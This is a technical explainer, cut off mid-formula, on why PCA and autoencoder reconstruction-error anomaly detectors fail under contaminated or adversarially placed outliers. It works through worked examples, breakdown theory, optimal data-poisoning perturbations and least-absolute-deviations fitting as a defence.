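# Adversarial outliers in PCA and autoencoder anomaly detection: why reconstruction error fails and how it is defended

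## How reconstruction error flags anomalies, and what makes an outlier adversarial

Anomaly detection finds data points that do not follow the pattern of the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment or an intruder's network traffic. Known anomalies are usually too rare to learn from, so most detectors learn what normal data looks like and score each point by how far it departs from that. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, Yuan and Wu (2022) call one large family of these detectors "reconstruction models". A reconstruction model compresses a data point into a few numbers and then restores the point from those numbers alone. The distance between the original and the restored copy, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score. A model fitted to normal data learns only the patterns of normal data, so it should restore a normal point well and an abnormal point badly.

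The oldest such model is principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901. Its best-known modern relative is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns how to compress data. If the training data for either model contains outliers (points that do not follow the normal pattern) as well as inliers (points that do), the model may learn to restore the outliers too, and a low score then no longer means that a point is normal. The damage depends heavily on where the outliers lie, which is why much of the theory deals with outliers in the worst possible positions.

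### PCA and the distance to a subspace

Suppose each data point is a list of $D$ numbers, say the readings of $D$ sensors, and that the analyst has centred the data by subtracting the mean. When the sensors move together, the points do not fill the whole $D$-dimensional space. They lie near a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the origin, whose dimension $d$ is smaller than $D$. PCA finds the $d$-dimensional subspace $L$ with the smallest sum of squared distances to the $N$ data points:

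$$\min_{L}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-P_Lx_i\|^2 .$$

Here $P_Lx$ is the projection of $x$ onto $L$, the point of $L$ closest to $x$. Textbooks more often describe PCA as a search for the directions in which the data varies most. *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery* (Lerman and Maunu, 2018) shows that the two descriptions agree. By Pythagoras, $\|x\|^2=\|P_Lx\|^2+\|x-P_Lx\|^2$. The left side does not depend on $L$, so minimizing the second term on the right is the same as maximizing the first. Unlike most problems in this field, this one can be solved directly, by taking $L$ to be the span of the top $d$ eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. This solution is unique whenever the $d$-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next.

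Writing $P$ for the projection onto the fitted subspace, the anomaly score of a point is

$$s(x)=\|x-Px\| .$$

If two sensors agree under normal operation, the inliers lie along the diagonal. A reading of (3, 3) projects to itself and scores 0. A reading of (3, −1) projects to (1, 1) and scores about 2.8, the distance between the two points. Many implementations report the mean squared error instead of this distance, which changes the scores but not the ranking.

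However, a reading of (300, 300) also scores 0, even if no training point ever exceeded 5. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves more generally that, if the training data is perfectly clean, some points arbitrarily far from all of it still have zero reconstruction error because they lie in the subspace. For this reason, statisticians have long plotted a second quantity, the "score distance", which measures how far a point's projection lies from the bulk of the other projections. The outlier map described in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) plots the distance to the subspace against this score distance. A point with a large score distance that lies close to the subspace is a good leverage point, since it can sharpen the fit. If it is also far from the subspace, it is a bad leverage point, and the PCA subspace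 tends to tilt towards it.

### Autoencoders, and why the linear case comes first

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps a data point to a shorter list of numbers called its latent code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to the original space. Training adjusts both to reduce the total reconstruction error, normally the sum of squared distances between inputs and outputs. Because the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, the network can fit a curved surface, while PCA can fit only a flat one.

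If the encoder and decoder are plain matrices, $E$ and $F$, the restored copy of $x$ is $FEx$ and training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-FEx_i\|^p ,$$

with $p=2$ for squared error. Lai, Zou and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, prove that this linear autoencoder is subspace fitting under another name. Let $p\ge 1$ and $d<D$, and let the data span at least $d$ dimensions. Then any minimising pair satisfies $FE=P$, where $P$ is the projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace that minimises $\sum_i\|x_i-Px_i\|^p$. The idea behind the proof is short. Whatever the matrices are, every output lies in some flat of at most $d$ dimensions, and nothing in that flat is closer to $x$ than the projection of $x$ onto it, so no pair of matrices can beat the best projection.

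With $p=2$ the result is the PCA subspace, an equivalence that Bouman and Heskes trace to Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989). With $p=1$ it is the subspace of least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of unsquared distances. Only the product $FE$ is fixed, so the encoder can stretch or rotate the latent code in any way that the decoder undoes. Two trained networks can therefore have quite different codes and give identical anomaly scores. These equivalences hold for true minimisers, which a training run may not reach.

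This equivalence is the reason to study the linear case first. Any arrangement of outliers that ruins PCA also ruins a fully trained linear autoencoder with squared error, and any theorem about the least-absolute-deviations subspace also applies to the linear autoencoder with $p=1$. Nonlinear networks have no comparable description. Lai and colleagues describe the general autoencoder as an attempt to project the data onto a well-behaved surface, but add that this idea can be made rigorous only for simple geometry.

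### Noise, contamination, poisoning and evasion

Real inliers rarely lie exactly on a subspace, because sensor noise moves each of them a little. PCA handles this noise well, and if the noise is Gaussian, minimising squared distances is the maximum-likelihood choice. In robustness theory, "noiseless" means that the inliers lie exactly on the subspace and "noisy" means that they lie only near it, whether or not the data also contain outliers.

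Contamination is the presence of outliers in training data that the analyst treats as normal, and it often occurs without anyone tampering with the data. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of 180 archaeological glass vessels from the 16th and 17th centuries, each recorded as a spectrum at 750 wavelengths. A plot made with a robust variant of PCA exposed a substantial number of bad leverage points among them. The same plot made with classical PCA did not, because the outlying vessels had tilted the fitted subspace towards themselves. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026), which presents a detector for tabular data, says it is often impractical to assume an anomaly-free training set. Most studies of detectors for industrial control systems still assume trustworthy training data, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

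In the glass data, whole data points are out of place. The name "robust PCA" now mostly refers to a different problem, in which scattered entries are wrong inside otherwise good points. Lerman and Maunu therefore use "robust subspace recovery" (RSR) for the problem of finding the inliers' subspace when whole points are corrupt. The distinction matters because theorems about scattered errors generally assume that the errors fall uniformly across the data table, while a corrupt point concentrates them in one place.

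Poisoning is deliberate contamination, in which an attacker who can write to the training data inserts or alters points to distort the fit. The fit depends only on the points' positions, so a poisoned point does the same harm as an accidental one in the same position, but the attacker can choose that position.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input at test time so that a trained detector misses it. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats evasion and poisoning of predictive models as separate attacks, as the OECD notes in its summary. In the two-sensor example, the reading of (300, 300) evades a detector even though its training data was clean and its subspace is exactly right. A robust fit therefore gives no protection against that reading, and a guarantee about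 training-time outliers does not extend to evasion.

Robustness theorems use "adversarial" in a broader sense that doesn't require an attacker. Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, place no restriction on the outliers except a limit on their number. The outliers may be enormous or tiny, and they may all lie on one line. A guarantee in this setting holds for every placement, so it covers an accident, a clumsy attacker and an attacker who knows both the inliers and the fitting method. When a method is proved to fail at some level of contamination, at least one placement of the outliers defeats it, but ordinary outliers at that level may do little harm.

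The papers usually state the limit on the number of outliers as a ratio of inliers to outliers. They call it the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), although it is unrelated to noise in the sense above. At a ratio of $r$, outliers make up $1/(1+r)$ of the points, so a ratio of 9 means that 10% of the points are outliers and a ratio of 1 means that half are. A method that works at a lower ratio is more robust.

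### From breakdown to exact recovery

In robust statistics, the standard measure of how much contamination an estimate can take is its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to drive the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, whose mean is 6.29. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28. A larger error would move the mean further, without limit. The breakdown point is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ numbers and about one half for the median.

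This definition fails for subspaces because they cannot be infinitely far apart. The usual distance between two subspaces of the same dimension is the largest angle between them, which cannot exceed 90 degrees. The definition would therefore imply that PCA never breaks down, but Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, points out that moving a single data point can bring the first principal component arbitrarily close to any direction.

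To fix this, Tyler suggested that breakdown occurs when contamination turns the component to a right angle with the one from clean data. Later work has kept this criterion. *Robust SVD Made Easy* (2024) extends it to whole subspaces, and *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) applies it to PCA with scattered wrong entries. In *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA*, Han, Kim and Jung (2025) distinguish weak breakdown, in which the corrupted subspace is partly orthogonal to the clean one, from strong breakdown, in which it is fully orthogonal.

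Anomaly detection can fail well before the fitted line reaches a right angle to the true one, which is breakdown in Tyler's sense. Suppose the inliers lie on a line through the origin and outliers have turned the fitted line by 30 degrees. An inlier 10 units from the origin then has a score of $10\sin 30^\circ=5$, while an outlier on the fitted line has a score of 0. The detector therefore ranks the inlier as more anomalous than the outlier, even though the fitted line is still 60 degrees short of breakdown.

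Maunu and Lerman use the much stricter standard of exact recovery, which requires the method to return the inliers' true subspace with no error, wherever the outliers are. Their breakdown point is the inlier-to-outlier ratio at which some placement of the outliers leaves a nonzero angle between the recovered subspace and the true one. Zhang and Lerman (2011), in *A Novel M-Estimator for Robust PCA*, had already argued for exact recovery on geometric grounds. Any data point, however large, lies in some subspace, so size alone cannot make it an outlier. A point is an outlier because it lies off the true subspace.

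Exact recovery is a sensible goal only when the inliers are noiseless. With noise, even a fit to the inliers alone would miss the true subspace slightly. Maunu and Lerman discuss very small noise but leave the general noisy case open. Han and colleagues instead bound the angle between the estimated and true subspaces. For their variant of PCA, which shortens very long data points before the fit, this bound grows in proportion to the contamination.

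The other drawback is that the threshold depends on the inliers, whereas the median's threshold of one half holds for any list of numbers. Suppose the true subspace is a plane, but all the inliers except one lie on a single line within it. An adversary can place two outliers on another line through the origin, outside the plane. The plane through the two lines then contains one more data point than the true plane does, so a method that looks for the plane containing the most points will choose the wrong one. Theorems about adversarial outliers therefore require the inliers to spread throughout their subspace, a condition called permeance.

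### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Angles between subspaces are useful in proofs, but in experiments researchers judge detectors by counting mistakes. A distorted fit can give outliers low scores, which statisticians call masking, or give inliers high scores, which they call swamping. The five measurements are an example of masking. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the wrong entry of 63.1 inflates both the mean and the standard deviation, so it is only 1.79 standard deviations away and the rule doesn't flag it.

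*Robust Orthogonal Complement Principal Component Analysis* (2014) measures masking as the share of outliers that the method misses and swamping as the share of good points that it flags. Machine learning papers call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. The paper treats masking as much more serious for estimation, since a missed outlier continues to distort the fit, while wrongly discarding an inlier often only reduces efficiency somewhat. The operator of a working detector may weigh the two errors differently if every false alarm requires an inspection.

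A small example illustrates the remaining measures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 points are outliers, and a detector flags 60 points, 40 of which are outliers.

- Recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, here 40/50 or 0.80. The false-negative rate is the remainder, 0.20.
- Precision is the share of flagged points that really are outliers, here 40/60 or 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73.
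- AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, is the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5.

Lai and colleagues left F1 out of their results because it requires a threshold, and choosing a good one usually means knowing roughly how many outliers there are. They reported AUC and average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it easier to compare across detectors, but it doesn't reflect damage that changes the scores without reordering them. If contamination halves every score, the AUC stays the same, but a detector with a threshold fixed beforehand may miss most of the outliers it used to catch.

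## Why a few chosen points can capture a squared-error fit

PCA minimises squared distances to the fitted line, and squaring gives a point far from the centre of the data much more weight than one near it. One distant outlier in the right position can outweigh a hundred inliers and turn the line towards itself. The outlier then has a low anomaly score and the inliers have high ones. An outlier closer to the centre can still tilt the line by a few degrees, which does less damage but is harder to notice and may be enough for an attacker.

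### Weight grows with squared length

For a line through the origin with unit direction $u$, PCA maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u^\top x_i)^2=u^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_ix_i^\top\Big)u .$$

The matrix in brackets is the covariance matrix multiplied by the number of points, so its top eigenvectors span the PCA subspace. Each data point adds one term $xx^\top$ to it. A point of length $r$ at an angle $\varphi$ to the line contributes $r^2\cos^2\varphi$ to the sum, so doubling its length quadruples its contribution, and a point ten times as long as a typical inlier contributes as much as a hundred such inliers in the same direction. An attacker can also use many shorter points instead of one long one, since 25 points of length 2 contribute exactly as much as one point of length 10 in the same direction.

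Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the influence function, the rate at which an estimate moves when a vanishingly small share of the data shifts to a chosen position. Fayomi, Pantazis and colleagues (2022) derive it for the first principal component in *Cauchy robust principal component analysis with applications to high-deimensional data sets*. If the outlier lies $p$ units along the fitted direction and $q$ units across it, the rate is proportional to $|pq|$. In any fixed direction neither parallel nor perpendicular to the fitted line, the rate therefore grows without limit, with the square of the outlier's distance from the center. It is zero for an outlier at 90 degrees to the line, where $p=0$. That zero is misleading because the influence function describes only tiny amounts of contamination, and an outlier at 90 degrees can determine the whole fit if it is far enough from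 the center.

### One outlier against a hundred inliers

Put 50 inliers at (1, 0) and 50 at (−1, 0), so that they lie exactly on the horizontal axis, and add one outlier at (0, $R$). The matrix that PCA uses is then

$$\sum_i x_ix_i^\top=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&R^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are the horizontal and vertical directions, with eigenvalues 100 and $R^2$. When $R$ is below 10, PCA returns the horizontal line and the outlier does no harm. At $R=10$, every line through the origin fits equally well. When $R$ is above 10, PCA returns the vertical line.

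With $R=9$ the line fits the inliers perfectly and the outlier scores 9. With $R=11$ the outlier lies on the fitted line and scores 0, while every inlier scores 1. This is complete masking and swamping, caused by an outlier that makes up less than 1% of the data. PCA fits the wrong line, the vertical one, because its total squared error is $100\times1^2=100$, while the horizontal line's is $11^2=121$. If the sum used unsquared distances, $R$ would have to exceed 100 to change the fit. Recentring the data after the outlier is added only raises the switching point from $R=10$ to about $R=10.05$.

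In higher dimensions an outlier can change the fit more easily, because it needs to outweigh only the weakest direction of the inliers' subspace. Suppose that 96 inliers lie at (±1, 0, 0) and four at (0, ±1, 0), and that the analyst fits a plane. The eigenvalues for the inliers are 96, 4 and 0. An outlier at (0, 0, 2.1) contributes 4.41, which exceeds 4, so the fitted plane keeps the first axis and replaces the second with the third. The outlier now scores 0 and the 96 inliers on the first axis still score 0, but the four on the second axis score 1, so the false alarms all fall on a rare kind of normal behaviour.

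### Tilting the line without capturing it

Now move the outlier in the first example to (5, 5). The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}125&25\\25&25\end{pmatrix},$$

and its top eigenvector makes an angle $\theta$ with the horizontal, where $\tan2\theta=2\times25/(125-25)=0.5$. The line tilts by about 13 degrees.

| Outlier | Line turns by | Score of each inlier | Score of the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
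| (0, 9) | 0° | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 11) | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 13.3° | 0.23 | 3.7 |

The outlier at (5, 5) still has the highest score in the data, although the tilt lowers that score from 5, its distance from the true line, to 3.7. But the tilt can hide later anomalies. A new reading at (4, 0.94) would have scored 0.94 on the clean fit, but on the tilted fit it scores almost exactly 0, less than any inlier. Its mirror image at (4, −0.94) now scores 1.83, about twice as much as before. The detector has become less sensitive on one side of the line and more sensitive on the other, which helps an attacker who knows in advance where the later anomaly will lie. Attackers of PCA monitors for network traffic have used tilts of this kind.

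A tilt is also harder to notice. The fitted line accounts for all of the squared length on the clean data, 87% with the outlier at (5, 5), and 55% with the outlier at (0, 11). In the last case every normal point also has a visible error, so an operator who knew the usual level of error would probably notice quickly.

An outlier at (0, 7.07) has the same length as one at (5, 5) but would not move the line at all, so placing an outlier straight across from the inliers is a poor way to tilt the line. In *Adversarial Principal Component Analysis*, Pimentel-Alarcón, Biswas and Solís-Lemus worked out the best position for one added outlier of fixed length when the inliers lie exactly on a subspace. The outlier should lean partly along the inliers' weakest direction and partly at right angles to the subspace. They compare this with a lever, where the part along the weak direction gives the outlier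 a grip and the other part pulls.

Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the weakest direction (the square root of its eigenvalue) divided by the outlier's length. If $\lambda$ is below 1, an outlier at right angles to that direction captures it. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the outlier is too short to capture the line but can still tilt it. The best angle between the outlier and the weak direction is then $\tfrac12\arccos(-1/\lambda^2)$, which lies between 45 and 90 degrees. The largest tilt $\theta$ satisfies $\sin2\theta=1/\lambda^2$, so it stays below 45 degrees. For the 100 inliers and an outlier of length 7.07, $\lambda^2=2$, the best angle is 60 degrees and the line tilts by 15 degrees, slightly more than the tilt from an outlier at (5, 5).

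Small tilts can add up when a detector keeps updating its fit. In a simulation, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues tracked a four-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space as new points arrived, rescaling the old estimate after each one so that its weakest direction always had five times the strength of a new point. About 5% of the points were outliers. Those in the worst position caused sharp jumps in the error, which then fell slowly as more inliers arrived. Outliers in random directions moved the estimate only slightly, and sometimes improved it. Because the rescaling limits the weight of old data, an attacker never has to outweigh all the earlier points.

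### An adversary who can alter every point

So far the attacker has added one point and left the inliers alone. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, consider an adversary who sees the entire data matrix $X$, whose columns are the data points, and may then change any entry. The adversary replaces $X$ with $X+\Delta X$, subject to an energy budget $\eta$:

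$$\|\Delta X\|_F\le\eta .$$

The left side is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Without a budget, the problem would be trivial because the adversary could replace the data with anything.

The adversary tries to maximise the Asimov distance between the subspaces that PCA finds before and after the change. This distance is the largest principal angle between them. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each further angle comes from the same search among directions perpendicular to those already paired. For example, two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their smallest principal angle is 0 and their largest is the angle at which they cross.

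An Asimov distance of 90 degrees therefore means the fit has lost at least one direction completely, but the others may be intact. Han and colleagues prove that replacing one point among $n$ can rotate one direction of a PCA subspace by 90 degrees, but rotating all $d$ directions that far takes $d$ points. A conference talk published by the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2021) used a measure that includes more than the largest angle and found a similar pattern. One added point can change one principal angle completely while hardly affecting the next.

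#### Moving all points along one direction

Li and colleagues first restrict the adversary to a rank-one change, $\Delta X=ab^\top$. Every data point moves along the same direction $a$, by an amount set by its entry in $b$. This still allows the adversary to alter one data point, insert one, or delete one feature, such as all the readings of a single sensor.

The answer depends on the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of the data matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. Each $\sigma_i$ measures the total spread of the data along the $i$-th principal direction $u_i$. If the clean data lies exactly on a $d$-dimensional subspace, the largest angle that the adversary can reach is

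$$\theta^*=\begin{cases}\arcsin(\eta/\sigma_d)&\text{if }\eta\le\sigma_d,\\ 90^\circ&\text{if }\eta>\sigma_d .\end{cases}$$

The optimal change shrinks the data along the weakest direction $u_d$ and adds spread in a direction outside the subspace, moving each point in proportion to its coordinate along $u_d$. For the 100 inliers on the horizontal axis, $\sigma_1=10$, so an adversary with a budget of 5 can turn the fitted line by 30 degrees. The adversary moves each inlier half a unit to the closest point on the new line, from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.43) or from (−1, 0) to (−0.75, −0.43). A single inserted outlier of length 5 uses the same energy but could tilt the line by only 7 degrees.

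The altered points all lie on the wrong line, and none stands out. A method that finds the line holding most of the data would also return the wrong line, because no inliers remain in their original places. Theorems on robust subspace recovery assume that the adversary leaves enough inliers untouched, so they don't cover this attack. Few attackers can rewrite a whole data set, though. The result may be mainly useful in practice as a guarantee, because the formula caps the damage from any rank-one change of a given energy, including an accidental one.

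#### The gap between singular values

Real data has some spread in the directions that PCA discards. Li and colleagues show that the energy an adversary then needs is determined by $\sigma_d-\sigma_{d+1}$, the difference between the weakest direction kept and the strongest one discarded. A rank-one change reaches 90 degrees once the energy budget satisfies $\eta\ge\sigma_d-\sigma_{d+1}$, by adding spread along $u_{d+1}$ until it matches the spread along $u_d$. If $\sigma_d=10$ and $\sigma_{d+1}=8$, a budget of 2 is enough, which with 100 data points means moving each by about 0.2. If $\sigma_{d+1}$ were 0, the adversary would need a budget of 10.

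Below this level the best rank-one change involves only the two directions at the boundary. It has the form

$$a=\eta(\cos\alpha\,u_d+\sin\alpha\,u_{d+1}),\qquad b=\cos\beta\,v_d+\sin\beta\,v_{d+1},$$

where the unit vector $v_i$ lists the data points' coordinates along $u_i$, divided by $\sigma_i$. The optimal angles satisfy

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta=-\frac{\eta\,\sigma_d}{\sigma_d^2-\sigma_{d+1}^2},\qquad \sin\alpha\sin\beta=\frac{\eta\,\sigma_{d+1}}{\sigma_d^2-\sigma_{d+1}^2}.$$

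The negative product shrinks the data along the direction PCA should keep, and the positive product stretches it along the direction PCA should discard.

If the adversary may use changes of any rank, turning the fitted subspace by 90 degrees needs a budget of only $(\sigma_d-\sigma_{d+1})/\sqrt2$, about 29% less than $\sigma_d-\sigma_{d+1}$. The adversary lowers $\sigma_d$ and raises $\sigma_{d+1}$ by equal amounts until they match. For the 100 inliers this takes a budget of 7.07. The adversary halves every horizontal coordinate and moves half of the points on each side up by 0.5 and the other half down by 0.5, which makes the vertical spread equal to the horizontal. Even in this general case, the optimal change has at most four non-zero entries when the matrix is written in terms of the data's principal directions.

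A small gap between $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_{d+1}$ makes it easier to turn the subspace by a large angle, but it also limits the harm. If PCA swaps $u_d$ for $u_{d+1}$, the subspace turns by 90 degrees and the total squared error on the original data rises by $\sigma_d^2-\sigma_{d+1}^2$. The rise is 36 if the singular values are 10 and 8, and 100 if they are 10 and 0. An analyst who chooses $d$ where the singular values drop sharply makes the subspace harder to turn, but a successful attack then increases reconstruction error more.

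#### Numerical results

Li and colleagues tested the formulas on random five-by-five matrices, fitting three-dimensional subspaces. At each budget, the best of 100,000 random changes of each type turned the subspace less than the optimal change did. On data lying exactly in a three-dimensional subspace, the optimal rank-one and unrestricted attacks did equally well up to $\eta=\sigma_3/\sqrt2$, where both turned the subspace by 45 degrees. Beyond that budget, the unrestricted attack turned it by 90 degrees. Both attacks beat the single added point of Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, as expected, since they can also move the existing points. On data of full rank, the unrestricted attack beat the rank-one attack at every budget.

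Their one test on real data used 60 gasoline samples, each with a spectrum measured at 401 wavelengths. They fitted four principal components to 80% of the samples and used them to predict octane ratings. Accuracy fell on both training and test samples as the attack budget grew. Under the unrestricted attack, it dropped sharply at $\eta=(\sigma_4-\sigma_5)/\sqrt2$, exactly where the theory predicts that the angle jumps to 90 degrees. This confirms that the angle matters for a practical prediction task, but they did not run an anomaly detector.

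A total budget also lets the adversary concentrate all the changes on a few points. *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) instead limits how far each data point may move. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, how vulnerable a line is depends on the sum of the absolute values of its unit vector's entries. That sum is 1 if the line follows a single coordinate axis and $\sqrt D$ if all $D$ entries are equal in size, so a pattern spread over many sensors is easier to distort than one confined to a few.

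### Why moving the alarm threshold does not help

A detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. When the outlier is at (0, 11), it scores 0 and each inlier scores 1. A threshold of 0.5 flags all 100 inliers and misses the outlier, while a threshold of 1 flags nothing. Only a threshold below 0 catches the outlier, and it also flags every inlier. The AUC is 0, the worst possible value.

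Moving the threshold can't correct the ranking when an outlier scores lower than an inlier, because any threshold low enough to catch the outlier also flags the inlier. If a distortion only rescales the scores, the ranking stays the same, and rescaling the threshold undoes the effect.

In this example an operator could get a perfect result by flagging the lowest scores instead of the highest, but only by knowing that the fit has failed. On clean data the same rule would flag the most normal points. It would also fail for the tilted line, where the order is only partly wrong, because the outlier at (5, 5) still has the highest score, followed by the inliers and then the later anomaly at (4, 0.94).

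How far a fit must turn before two points can change places follows from an inequality that Li and colleagues prove for regression residuals. If the subspace turns by an Asimov distance of $\theta$, the distance from a point $x$ to the subspace changes by at most $\|x\|\sin\theta$. An outlier $y$ therefore stays above an inlier $x$ as long as

$$s(y)-s(x)>(\|x\|+\|y\|)\sin\theta ,$$

where $s$ is the score on the clean fit. For the tilt of 13 degrees and an inlier of length 1, the right side is about 1.9 for the outlier at (5, 5), whose clean score of 5 clears it easily. For the anomaly at (4, 0.94) the right side is about 1.2, more than its clean score of 0.94, so the inequality gives it no protection. The points most at risk are those that lie far out but only slightly off the subspace.

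Deleting the highest-scoring points and refitting can make matters worse. *On the Rotational Invariant L1-Norm PCA* (2019) warns that outliers are hard to identify before the fit and that analysts often remove other points by mistake. With the outlier at (0, 11), the highest scores all belong to inliers. Deleting ten of them lowers the horizontal eigenvalue from 100 to 90, while the outlier still contributes 121 in the vertical direction.

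## What absolute-error fitting resists, and what still breaks it

Squaring the distances is what allows one distant point to outweigh a hundred inliers, so an obvious remedy is to leave them unsquared. The least-absolute-deviations subspace is the $d$-dimensional subspace $L$ that minimises

$$F(L)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-P_Lx_i\| .$$

In the example with 100 inliers, the outlier at (5, 5) tilted the PCA line by 13 degrees, but it doesn't tilt the line fitted with absolute error at all. An outlier far enough from the origin still tilts that line, though, and the subspace that minimizes absolute error is much harder to compute than the PCA subspace.

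Summing absolute errors is an older idea than least squares. Lerman, McCoy and colleagues (2012), in *Robust computation of linear models by convex relaxation*, count Galileo, Boscovich and Laplace among its early proponents. Statisticians first applied it to perpendicular distances in the late 1980s, for subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and later extended it to subspaces of other dimensions.

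### Two methods with similar names

Entrywise L1 fitting adds up the absolute errors in each coordinate. If a point differs from its reconstruction by (3, 4), the entrywise error is 7, while the distance is 5. Rotating the axes can change the entrywise error but not the distance. Entrywise fitting suits data with scattered wrong entries. In *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery*, Lerman, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that algorithms built for scattered errors typically do poorly when whole points are corrupt, and vice versa.

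L1-norm PCA maximises the absolute size of the projections instead of minimising the distances from the points to the line. For a line with unit direction $u$, it maximises $\sum_i|u^\top x_i|$. The two goals are equivalent when the projections and distances are squared, by Pythagoras' theorem, but they differ without the squares. In the running example, L1-norm PCA tilts the line by 2.7 degrees when the outlier is at (5, 5) and by 5.1 degrees when it is at (0, 9), where it does not tilt ordinary PCA's line at all. Maunu and Lerman therefore list L1-norm PCA and least absolute deviations as separate families.

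### The hundred inliers under absolute error

The inliers are again at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), 50 at each. Let the outlier have length $r$ and lie at an angle $\varphi$ to the horizontal. A line at angle $\theta$ then has total error

$$F(\theta)=100\,|\sin\theta|+r\,|\sin(\theta-\varphi)| .$$

Both terms curve downwards between the inliers' line and the outlier's line, so their sum has no minimum there and the best line must be one of those two. The inliers' line, which is horizontal, has error $r\sin\varphi$, and the outlier's line has error $100\sin\varphi$. The inliers' line therefore has the smaller error whenever $r$ is below 100, whatever the angle.

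| Outlier | PCA line turns by | Least-absolute-deviations line turns by | Outlier's score on the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 9) | 0° | 0° | 9 |
| (0, 11) | 90° | 0° | 11 |
| (5, 5) | 13.3° | 0° | 5 |
| (0, 101) | 90° | 90° | 0 |

In the first three rows, every inlier scores 0, and the later anomaly at (4, 0.94), which the tilted PCA line had masked, again has its clean score of 0.94. In the last row, the outlier scores 0 and every inlier scores 1, the same complete reversal that occurs with PCA at (0, 11).

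### Why the line stays put, and why length still counts

Suppose a point lies $p$ units along the fitted line and $q$ units across it. If the line turns slightly towards the point, the squared distance falls at a rate of $2|pq|$ per radian, but the unsquared distance falls at a rate of only $|p|$. For a general subspace, the derivative of the distance depends on the matrix

$$\frac{P_Lx\,(x-P_Lx)^\top}{\|x-P_Lx\|} .$$

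Dividing the residual $x-P_Lx$ by its length leaves only its direction. But the projection $P_Lx$ keeps its full length, so an outlier ten times as far away at the same angle pulls on the fit ten times as hard, compared with a hundred times under squared error.

Squaring also changes how the inliers affect the fit. If the line turns away from an inlier of length 1 by an angle $\theta$, the squared distance is $\sin^2\theta$, which is flat at $\theta=0$, so any net pull tilts the line a little. The unsquared distance $|\sin\theta|$ has a corner at zero, so it starts growing immediately, at a rate equal to the inlier's length. Turning the line toward the outlier at (5, 5) initially reduces that outlier's distance by 5 per radian but increases the inliers' total distance by 100 per radian, so the line stays where it is.

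Any exponent above 1 removes the corner. With an exponent of 1.5, the outlier at (5, 5) tilts the line by about 0.7 degrees. *l_p-Recovery of the Most Significant Subspace among Multiple Subspaces with Outliers* (Lerman and Zhang, 2010) proves that for exponents above 1, the inliers' subspace can be a minimum only if the outliers' pulls cancel exactly. Exact cancellation has probability zero when the outliers are drawn at random from a distribution that does not favour any flat.

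Noise also rounds off the corner in the absolute-error objective, because noisy inliers no longer lie exactly on the line, so outliers can again tilt the fit slightly. In Lerman and Zhang's random model, when distances are raised to a power of at most 1, the error of the best-fitting subspace is at most proportional to the noise.

### When local search and the best fit disagree

An outlier at right angles to the true line has $p=0$, so it doesn't pull the fit away from that line, however distant it is. With the outlier at (0, 1000), the vertical line is by far the best fit, but the horizontal line is still a local minimum because turning it slightly in either direction increases the total error. A search that starts at the horizontal line and moves in small steps will stay there.

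With the outlier at (0, 0.1) instead, the horizontal line is the global minimum, but the vertical line is also a local minimum. A local search can therefore find either the right line or the wrong one, depending on where it starts, regardless of which is the global minimum.

Lerman and Zhang work out the general case of one outlier. If the inliers' lengths add up to $S$, the inliers' line is a local minimum when $S>r\cos\varphi$, and the outlier's line is one when $r>S\cos\varphi$. There are no others. For an outlier at $(s,s)$ and the 100 inliers, this gives four ranges:

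| Position of the outlier $(s,s)$ | Local minima | Best line |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ below 50 | inliers' line only | inliers' line |
| $s$ from 50 to 70.7 | both lines | inliers' line |
| $s$ from 70.7 to 100 | both lines | outlier's line |
| $s$ above 100 | outlier's line only | outlier's line |

With many outliers $y$ and a true line of unit direction $u$, the condition for a local minimum becomes

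$$\sum_{\text{inliers}}\|x\|\;>\;\Big\|\sum_{\text{outliers}}(u^\top y)\,\frac{y-Py}{\|y-Py\|}\Big\| ,$$

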